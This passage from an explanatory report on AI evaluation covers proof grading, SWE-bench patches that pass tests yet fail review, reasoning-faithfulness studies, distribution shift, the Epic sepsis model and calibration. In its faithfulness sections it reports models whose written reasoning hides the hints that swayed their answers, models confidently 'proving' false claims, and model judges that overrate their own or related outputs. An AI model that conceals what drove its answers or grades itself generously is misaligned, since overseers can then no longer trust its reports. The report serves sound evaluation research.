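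*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that official graders at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gave a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models 30 of 42 points, one more than a gold medal required. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), written by the makers of the software agent it describes, reports that Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. Another frontier model graded those proofs, and three former medallists reviewed its grading.

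A model that proves true statements well may still "prove" false ones. The MathArena team wrote false versions of claims from recent research papers, then asked models to prove them. Any such proof must contain an error, so a model passed only if it rejected the statement or admitted that it had no proof. GPT-5.5 passed in 71.7% of cases. Its predecessor GPT-5.4, which had scored 95.2% on the USAMO, passed in 37.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4.5%. Unless someone checks the proof, a confident, well-written proof from these models is weak evidence that the statement is true.

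### Code that passes the tests

The usual outcome grader for program code is a set of automatic tests. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, counts a patch (a proposed code change) as correct if it passes such tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, first compared test results with its own staff's code review on 18 tasks.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger comparison on 95 tasks. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Nearly all of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by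 68%. For example, a rate of 34% counts as 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches may have worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the reported problem. METR also counted the patches that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, and the models' scores were still roughly half of what the tests suggested, so fussiness about final details doesn't explain the gap.

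The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. In a small sample, METR found this error in 1 of 27 problems.

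### Do the written steps show what produced the answer?

Turpin and colleagues ran the basic experiment on faithfulness in 2023. They gave models questions with added text that suggested a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the added text significantly shifted the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

In the version researchers now use, a model answers a multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researchers count its answer as influenced. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

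Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions, which produced 10,276 answers influenced by a hint. The rate depended strongly on the kind of hint.

| Hint | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
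| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. However, Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in the meantime. Classifying the same answers differently also raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The exact percentages therefore mean little on their own, but every model sometimes followed a hint without acknowledging it.

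Because these hints pointed to wrong options, an ordinary test would catch most of the resulting errors. When a hint points to the right option, a test that grades only the final answer counts the copied answer as correct. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The study covers only one model and one kind of puzzle, but it suggests that the reasoning may be least complete when the answer is right.

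Reasoning models write a long working text before their answer, but many products show users only a shortened version or none of it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search of 10,506 answers influenced by a hint. The hint appeared in the working text but not in the answer in 55.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. A keyword can occur without any acknowledgment that the hint mattered, so the search may overstate how often the working text discloses the hint's influence.

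Researchers can also test faithfulness by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), they inserted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into the working text. With the more extreme insertions, DeepSeek-R1 gave its usual answer 26.4% of the time, down from 99.7%, so the text clearly influenced the answer. When the researchers asked about the change, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the inserted reasoning only 5.1% of the time. A model's working text can show what influenced its answer even when its later explanation leaves that influence out.

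Training affects how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes a chess model whose training also checked its intermediate reasoning, including its written estimates of each move's chance of winning. When the researchers corrupted those estimates, the model changed its move in over 93% of positions, compared with 41.5% for a model trained without these checks. The comparison model often wrote nearly the same estimate for every move, or none at all.

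### How can anyone check the steps?

Step-by-step grading would catch the two cancelling errors, but it can also reject sound work that looks unusual. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested this with altered but still valid derivations. Three open models wrongly rejected between 75.6% and 85.3% of them. An unfamiliar derivation could even lead a model to reject a correct final answer. Averaging the step scores, as Advani did, is also a problem because a single fatal error in a long proof barely lowers the average.

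Formal proof checking is much stricter. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies every inference. A proof that passes is valid for the statement as written in Lean, but that statement may not match the original problem, and the formal proof may leave out part of the informal argument. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to compare the formal and informal versions after Lean has accepted the proof, which brings back some of the uncertainty that Lean removed.

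Language models rarely get far enough on research-level proofs for anyone to compare their answers with their reasoning. When the MathArena team asked models to prove results from recent papers in Lean, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 17.1% each.

Running code to do the calculations has a similar weakness, because if a model misreads the question, the program computes the answer to the wrong problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) examined two methods that had raised scores on fixed maths tests and found that they didn't make models more robust when the questions varied.

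Model judges are cheap and can read ordinary prose, but early ones gave scores that were far too high. In the 2025 olympiad study, OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 out of 42 points, while the experts gave them 0.9. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, scored closer to the experts but favoured solutions from OpenAI's models.

The best judges have improved a great deal. The MathArena team compared the grades that three of them gave on the 2026 USAMO with the final grades after human review.

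| Proofs written by | After human review | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.4's grades were almost exactly right for all three sets of proofs. Gemini and Claude graded the strongest set accurately but were too generous with the weaker ones, where a judge is most needed. The human reviewers checked the solutions after a jury of these models had graded them, which may have pulled the human grades towards the jury's. The official IMO grading avoids this problem. The Nemotron system's own verifiers gave its proofs about 32 points, while the official score was 30 and the gold cutoff was 29.

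Combining judges can cancel some errors. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes a majority vote of three cheap models, chosen partly because Gemma gave too much credit and DeepSeek gave too little. A vote helps less if all the judges miss the same error.

When a model reviews its own answer and agrees with it, that agreement is poor evidence that either the answer or the review is right. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to write explanations of a specified quality, including deliberately flawed ones, and then to judge them. The models varied widely in how often their judgements matched the quality they had been told to produce. In a separate medical test, the more consistent models were also more likely to repeat mistakes that doctors had identified.

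### Does a faulty route matter if the answer is right?

Someone who needs 15% of 80 just once has little reason to care how the model got 12. The steps matter if the user wants to see them, as in a proof or a maths lesson, or if they help predict what the model will do with the next problem.

Checking whether a model's stated steps are valid does little to predict its later answers unless the steps are also faithful, meaning that the model really used them. If the model recalled that 15% of 80 is 12 and made up the steps afterwards, the 0.2 in those steps reveals little about how it will handle 15% of 200. Even if the model did use a faulty method, that predicts failure only on problems where the faulty method and a sound one give different answers.

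The study by Song and colleagues has a clear case in which the steps did give a warning. They turned each maths problem into a true-or-false question by proposing either the correct answer or a wrong one. These are the results for Gemma 7B, a small model from Google.

| Form of the question | Final answer right | All steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed answer is correct, so "true" is right | 98.3% | 57.0% |
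| Proposed answer is wrong, so "false" is right | 10.0% | 45.7% |

Gemma answered "true" almost every time. It would have scored 98.3% on a test with only correct proposals, although at least 42% of its right answers came with faulty steps. When given the same problems as open questions, it got 58.7% right, close to the 57.0% of solutions with sound steps.

The steps were a worse guide for other models. On logic questions with a correct proposed answer, Llama 3 8B gave sound steps 74.7% of the time, but it answered only 53.7% of the open versions correctly.

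A more direct test would take problems a model got right, separate them by whether the steps were sound, change the numbers, and compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. None of these studies did that, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that right answers tend to come with better reasoning, as graded by a model, and that reasoning gets worse when researchers alter the questions. But reasoning scores dropped by only about two points on a 100-point scale, and the correlation between reasoning and right answers doesn't show that bad steps caused the wrong ones.

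*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) found that weaker derivations can even accompany more robust answers. Models trained to write down their intermediate results less often fell back on recognising patterns. Their final answers held up better when the researchers changed the problems, but their derivations did not show the same improvement. A developer who finds faulty steps behind right answers therefore still has to test the model on changed problems to learn whether the faults matter.

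## What happens on inputs unlike the test data?

A test shows how a system handles inputs like those in the test. The data usually change after release, and the damage depends on what changes.

### Three kinds of shift

The kinds of input a system receives can change while the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, suppose a park uses a program to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. When the park puts cameras in another forest, the photographs have new angles, lighting and backgrounds, but the right answer for a photograph of a zebra is still "zebra".

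The mix of subgroups can also change. In the earlier example, a system's score fell from 95% to 81% only because rare cases became more common.

The correct answer for a given input can also change. If a government raises the income at which people must file a tax return, a chatbot that answers the same question with last year's threshold will be wrong.

A data source has a distribution P(x)·P(y|x), where P(x) is how often each input x occurs and P(y|x) is how likely each answer y is to be right for that input. The new forest changes P(x), and the new tax rule changes P(y|x). When only the mix of subgroups changes, each subgroup keeps its own distribution but makes up a different share of the total.

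### New photographs for old tests

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to avoid any shift in the data. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, by repeating the steps used to make the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Every model was still less accurate on the new sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

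| ImageNet model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (before neural networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet (best on the original test) | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Chance could not explain the drops, because 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one point. The results also didn't fit the theory that developers had overused the original tests, which they had relied on for almost ten years to choose between models. Overuse should have left the newest models with little gain on the new images, but they gained more on those than on the old ones. The results closely followed a straight line, new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points, so a model ten points better on the old ImageNet test was about eleven points better on the new one.

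Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the models recovered almost exactly their original scores. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the difficulty to how the new set was matched to the old one. Recht and colleagues had matched them by the share of human annotators who agreed that an image fitted its label. With few annotators per image, some images get a high share by luck, so a set chosen this way can contain harder images than its measurements suggest. Correcting for this left only 3.6 of the 11.7 lost points unexplained, give or take 1.5. The retest is therefore good evidence that a small difference in how people select test items can move a score by ten points, though only weakly supports the idea that the models had learned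 ImageNet's quirks.

### What the line predicts

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models to see whether such lines also appear under larger shifts. Three of their tests came from WILDS, a 2021 collection of datasets with shifts from real applications. In one, models trained to classify land use in satellite images from 2002 to 2013 were tested on images from 2016 to 2018. The other two used images from wildlife cameras in new places and tissue slides from a new hospital.

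Miller and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the old data against its accuracy on the new data. They stretched both axes near 0% and 100% with the probit function, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, because a straight line on an ordinary scale would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible for accuracy. For the satellite images, a straight line on the stretched axes accounted for 98.4% of the variation between 162 models. Old and new methods fell on the same line. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved it along the line but not above it.

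A simple model of the data shows how a shift can lower every classifier's accuracy without changing their ranking. Suppose two categories form two round clouds of points, and the shift moves the clouds closer together without changing their spread. If the distance between their centres shrinks to 70% of its old value, the probit of every classifier's accuracy also shrinks to about 70%. A classifier with 90% accuracy on the old data then gets about 82% on the new data, one with 95% gets about 88%, and one with 99% gets about 95%. The derivation assumes that the data has many input dimensions and that any other movement of the clouds is in a random direction, unrelated to what the classifiers learned.

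If models' scores on the test data and on a hospital's own patients fall along a line, the hospital can use that line to predict which of two models will do better on its patients, and by roughly how much. Fitting the line takes labelled examples from those patients and scores from several models, and a line fitted at one hospital may not fit another. The line also predicts only average performance, so it can't identify the patients for whom a model fails.

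### Where the line breaks

For tissue slides, a model's accuracy at the original hospitals did not reliably predict its accuracy at a new one. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals' slides differed mainly in how they were stained and imaged. The spread remained after averaging each model's results over ten training runs, so the random seed, which distinguished D'Amour and colleagues' fifty copies of a model, was not the only cause.

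How well a model's accuracy on the original test pictures predicts its accuracy on noisy ones depends on the type of noise. When Miller and colleagues added plain random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, a straight-line fit between the two accuracies accounted for only 44% of the variation across models. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures, the fit accounted for 93%.

Training a model on other data first can also move it off the line. For the wildlife photographs, models that were first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained on the wildlife photographs alone. For the satellite images, both groups followed the same line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles help with wildlife photographs but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

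Sometimes the line slopes downwards. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found several cases where higher accuracy on the old data went with lower accuracy on the new data. The two scanner classifiers discussed earlier show this pattern, because the one that read the mark was more accurate at the first hospital and less accurate at the second. In such cases, a developer who keeps only the model with the highest score on the old data will discard the one that works better on the new data, and a researcher who selects models this way may never see the pattern.

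*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) deliberately produced a downward slope by combining wrong labels with a shortcut. In one experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit partly predicted its label in the training data. With few wrong labels, models that did better on the old data also did better on new data where colour was less informative, but with many wrong labels, they did worse on the new data. In a similar experiment on satellite images, stopping training before the models had fitted all the wrong labels restored the upward slope. Wrong labels and shortcuts are both common in practice, so developers can't assume the slope is upward.

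### Scoring the worst group

Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro use the term "hidden stratification" for a label that combines subgroups the data do not distinguish. For example, a dataset might label every tumour "cancer", although one rare type is much harder to see. They describe three ways to look for such subgroups. An expert can list the likely ones in advance and label them, someone can look for patterns in the model's errors, or a program can sort the images into clusters and compare accuracy between them.

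Once the groups have labels, a developer can report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group. Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the data. If accuracy within each group stays the same, changing those shares can't push overall accuracy below the worst group's. In the example with 97% accuracy on common cases and 57% on rare ones, overall accuracy can't fall below 57%.

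*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines groups by combining a misleading cue with the correct label. For the scanner mark, this gives four groups.

| Group at the first hospital | Patients | Mark classifier right | Lung classifier right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, mark present | 475 | 100% | 85% |
| Healthy, no mark | 475 | 100% | 85% |
| Ill, no mark | 25 | 0% | 85% |
| Healthy, mark present | 25 | 0% | 85% |

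The mark classifier has the better average accuracy (95%), but its worst-group accuracy is zero. The developer could have discovered this using only the first hospital's data. At the second hospital, each group contains 250 patients, so a shortcut can also fail because the mix of groups changes.

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all examples. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues proposed lowering the loss of the group with the highest loss instead. Their method weights each group's loss and raises the weights of groups with a high loss as training proceeds. The 25 ill patients without a mark can then influence the model as much as the 475 with one.

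On its own, this method often fails with large neural networks, because they can memorise the 25 patients. That brings the training loss for those patients close to zero and leaves the method nothing to correct, although new patients like them still get wrong diagnoses. Sagawa and colleagues had to limit how closely the network fitted its training data, for example by stopping training early. The method also causes the lung classifier to make more errors overall at the first hospital, and it needs someone to label the groups. *Invariance Pair Guidance* points out that some groups may be missing from the training data altogether, so the method cannot reweight them.

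Automatic searches can look for weak groups even when nobody has labeled the groups in advance. A typical search takes the network's internal description of each test item, clusters similar items, and lists the clusters with unusually low accuracy for a person to inspect. This can reveal a weak group that nobody had thought of, but it can also flag a cluster that scored low by chance. Suppose a search examines 50 clusters of 40 items each, and the model's true accuracy is 90% on all of them. At least one cluster will, more likely than not, score 78% or lower. A developer should therefore collect new examples of a suspicious group and test again before trying to fix the problem.

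### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 (AUC is the ranking measure used earlier for the pneumonia models).

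Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63. At a score of 6 or higher, the model raised alerts for 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the alerts were correct. Of the 843 sepsis cases it caught, only 183 involved patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so it rarely flagged sepsis that doctors weren't already treating.

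Epic and the hospital measured sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and left out scores from after the intervention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one. Much of the gap between the two results therefore came from how sepsis was measured rather than from differences between the patients.

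The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a follow-up study that isolated the effect of timing. Researchers took the scores the model had already given to 77,000 patients and varied only the point at which they stopped counting them.

| Scores counted | Patient with sepsis ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
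| Before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Guessing would give 50%. The researchers suspect that the model picked up signs of the doctors' suspicion, such as tests and treatments. That is a shortcut, like the ink on the skin photographs, and it worked only after the prediction had lost most of its value.

Epic disputed the 2021 study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Results also differed between hospitals. In outside tests of the original model, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, as good as Epic's own figure (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

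Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had begun work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The new version, released in 2022, uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

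| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

These AUCs agree with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. Its AUC stayed at 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any suspicion. But each hospital needs its own threshold. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Most alerts are still false, and the study did not measure whether the model saves lives. It also counted only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so it left out cases that everyone missed.

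In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Changing a problem that a chatbot can solve

It is hard to tell which inputs are unlike a language model's training data, so researchers take a problem that the model solves and change something that shouldn't matter. Suppose a baker makes 48 rolls and sells 30, so 18 are left. A tester can rename the baker, change the numbers, or add that six of the rolls were slightly burnt. With the burnt rolls added, a model that subtracts every other number in the problem from the first will answer 12 instead of 18.

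*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects many such tests. Some reorder the options of a multiple-choice question or the premises of an argument. Others rename the variables in a piece of code, or swap what is known in a maths problem with what the model has to find. The survey attributes the drops in accuracy to models not being robust or having fitted public test questions too closely. The tests need careful design, because language models make more mistakes with longer numbers. If the new numbers are longer than the old ones, part of any drop comes from the harder arithmetic.

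Most of the studies in the survey date from 2023 to 2025, and some of the weaknesses they describe have become less severe. GPT-3 largely failed tests of whether it could work out what another person believes. GPT-4o and o1-mini passed many of the standard tests, but small changes to them still caused errors. A 2025 study reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed when logic puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi became complex enough, though a critic argued that the experiment's design had unfairly affected the scores.

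Changes in wording now seem to have modest effects on average, as in the medical stress test and *Brittlebench* described earlier. Princeton's *Key Findings* also reports that robustness has saturated for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, although agents still differ in their sensitivity to the wording of instructions.

A small edit that changes the right answer is harder for models to handle. The MathArena team made such edits to published theorems, producing false versions that still look like theorems. GPT-5.5 passed that test almost twice as often as GPT-5.4 but still failed more than a quarter of the time, so this weakness is shrinking quickly but remains large. Average scores on reworded problems would not reveal this weakness, because rewording leaves the original answer correct.

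### Can a system notice that an input is unfamiliar?

If a system could recognise unfamiliar inputs, it could pass them to a person. The simplest detector uses the probabilities a classifier already computes and flags any input whose highest probability is below a threshold. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel established this as the standard baseline.

Suppose a classifier gives an image raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for three types of tumour. To turn these into probabilities, it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The highest probability is 94%. Another image scores 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, so its highest probability is only 40%. A detector that flags images whose highest probability is below 70% would flag only the second image.

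The probabilities compare the known categories only with one another. A fourth type of tumour that shares one striking feature with the first might get scores of 6, 1 and 0, which give the first type a probability of 99%. The baseline detector passes the image because the classifier relies on that shared feature. Other detectors measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal description. They can catch cases that the baseline misses, but if the network has learned to ignore the feature that makes the new tumour different, the distance will be small.

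A detector that examines one input at a time cannot catch some shifts. Each input is as familiar as before if only the mix of inputs changes, and a question may be word for word the same even though a new tax rule has changed its correct answer. Comparing batches of inputs over time can reveal a change in the mix, but detecting a change in the correct answers requires up-to-date answers to compare with.

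False alarms are also a problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the ordinary ones. Of its 585 flags, 495 are false.

When developers know where a model is weak, a simple rule may work better. The new Epic model gives unstable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Epic recommends ignoring those scores. This leaves some patients without a usable warning. At the four health systems, between 9.8% and 30.1% of visits with sepsis met the criteria for sepsis within that first hour and without a blood count.

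### Do better metrics bring better reliability?

CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* argues against relying on improvements in the measures discussed here to produce a reliable system. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023), the Stanford study of image models mentioned earlier, scored each model on five properties: ordinary accuracy, accuracy after a shift, resistance to deliberate attacks, calibration, and detection of unfamiliar inputs. The five were largely independent. For example, training on edited copies of the images helped with shifts but did not clearly improve calibration or detection. If improving one measured property leaves the other four unchanged, it may also leave unmeasured properties unchanged, including performance in actual use.

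The satellite images are a counterexample for one pair of properties, since accuracy before the shift predicted accuracy after it almost perfectly, but it did not on the tissue slides. Corso and colleagues also allow for exceptions that depend on the dataset, so evaluators have to check for each task whether one metric predicts another.

The main general exception was pre-training on other data, which raised the combined reliability score by more than 10% but slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. Evidence from agents suggests that the argument still applies, at least in part, to large language models, even though they all start with pre-training. In Princeton's findings, recent models are noticeably better calibrated, but their ability to distinguish tasks they will solve from tasks they won't has improved on some tests and worsened on others. Rabanser and colleagues found only a modest overall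 improvement in reliability over 18 months of model releases.

That last result depends partly on how Rabanser and colleagues defined reliability. In their plain-language post, they explain that they designed the metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them, and they concede that the choice was somewhat subjective. They chose the metrics before running the experiments, so they are less likely to have picked them to fit the conclusion.

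The sepsis model supports a narrower version of CSET's argument. The old version's good AUC was misleading because Epic had calculated it against the wrong definition of sepsis and at the wrong time. With a better definition and scores from before the diagnosis, the new version improved on every performance measure Wong and colleagues compared, at all four sites. A hospital still has to find out whether its staff can cope with the alerts and whether more patients survive.

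## How is confidence checked against accuracy?

Many systems attach a confidence to each answer, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be right. A classifier's confidence is usually the probability it gives its top category, and a language model can write its confidence as a percentage in its reply.

Calibration means that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system can have either property without the other.

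### Scoring 200 answers

Suppose a system answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right. It answers another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p. The usual measure of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

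ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The 90% bin has a gap of 0.20 and the 60% bin has none. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.10.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence c and outcome o, where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (c − o)²

At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 49 over 200 answers, which gives a Brier score of 0.245, where lower is better. The best expected score comes from stating the true chance of being right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 90% gives 0.25.

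Discrimination has its own measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the AUC used earlier for the pneumonia models, applied to right and wrong answers instead of ill and healthy patients:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence than wrong answer) + ½ × P(they tie)

The system has 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 2,800 pairs, and the two tie in 4,500. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (2,800 + 2,250) ÷ 9,100, or about 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

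Suppose a second system gives the same 200 answers but states 65% confidence every time, and a third states 70% wherever the first stated 90%.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| Always 65% | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 70% or 60% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.55 |

The system that always states 65% is perfectly calibrated, because 130 of its 200 answers are right, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to check. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) warn in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a system can bring its ECE to zero by giving the same uninformative forecast for every input.

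It also has a better Brier score than the first system, whose confidence does carry some information. This is because the Brier score has three parts. The first depends only on overall accuracy, and at 65% accuracy it is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Miscalibration adds to this, and separating better answers from worse ones subtracts from it. The first system's miscalibration adds 0.02 (half of 0.20²), while its separation subtracts only 0.0025.

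The opposite case is a system that gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, and anyone who noticed the pattern could find every error. But with 65% accuracy, its ECE would be about 0.35, and a user who trusted the stated confidence would see no reason to check any of its answers.

### 80% confident about everything

Calibration is an average, so it can hide differences between subgroups, as accuracy can. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard cases, and a system assigns 80% confidence to all of them. It is right on 95% of the easy cases and 65% of the hard ones. Overall accuracy is 80% and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, although confidence is 15 points too low for easy cases and 15 points too high for hard ones. If hard cases later make up 80% of the inputs, accuracy falls to 71% while confidence stays at 80%.

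*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes how predictions that are calibrated for a group can still harm its members. A bank could give every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. If that probability matched the community's average repayment rate, the predictions would be calibrated for the community, but the bank would still refuse loans to members who could easily repay.

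Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, where groups may overlap. For each group S and each stated confidence v, the accuracy of S's answers at v must be within a small tolerance α of v. Meeting this requirement for every conceivable group would take practically perfect predictions, so they limit the list to groups that a simple rule, such as a combination of four attributes, can pick out from the data.

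The basic method adjusts the predictions of a trained model. A program looks for a group and a confidence level where confidence and accuracy differ too much, then shifts those predictions to close the gap. It then searches again, because correcting one group can worsen the gap in an overlapping group. In the example, it would raise the confidence for easy cases to 95% and lower it for hard ones to 65%. This improves the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375 and the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.73. The new confidence levels also stay calibrated when the mix of easy and hard cases changes.

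Multicalibration requires more data and computation than ordinary calibration. With 20 groups and ten confidence levels, a developer has to estimate 200 gaps between confidence and accuracy. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) describes full multicalibration as practically infeasible for tasks with more than a few answer categories. A separate correction step also uses up labelled examples. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites work by Hansen and colleagues in which ordinary calibration sometimes left subgroups better calibrated than holding back part of the data for multicalibration.

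Someone must also choose the groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) describes the common practice of testing a fixed list of groups that people can interpret. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Meta that needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It trains decision trees on those features and the model's prediction to find regions where the prediction is off. It stops when further corrections no longer help on held-out data.

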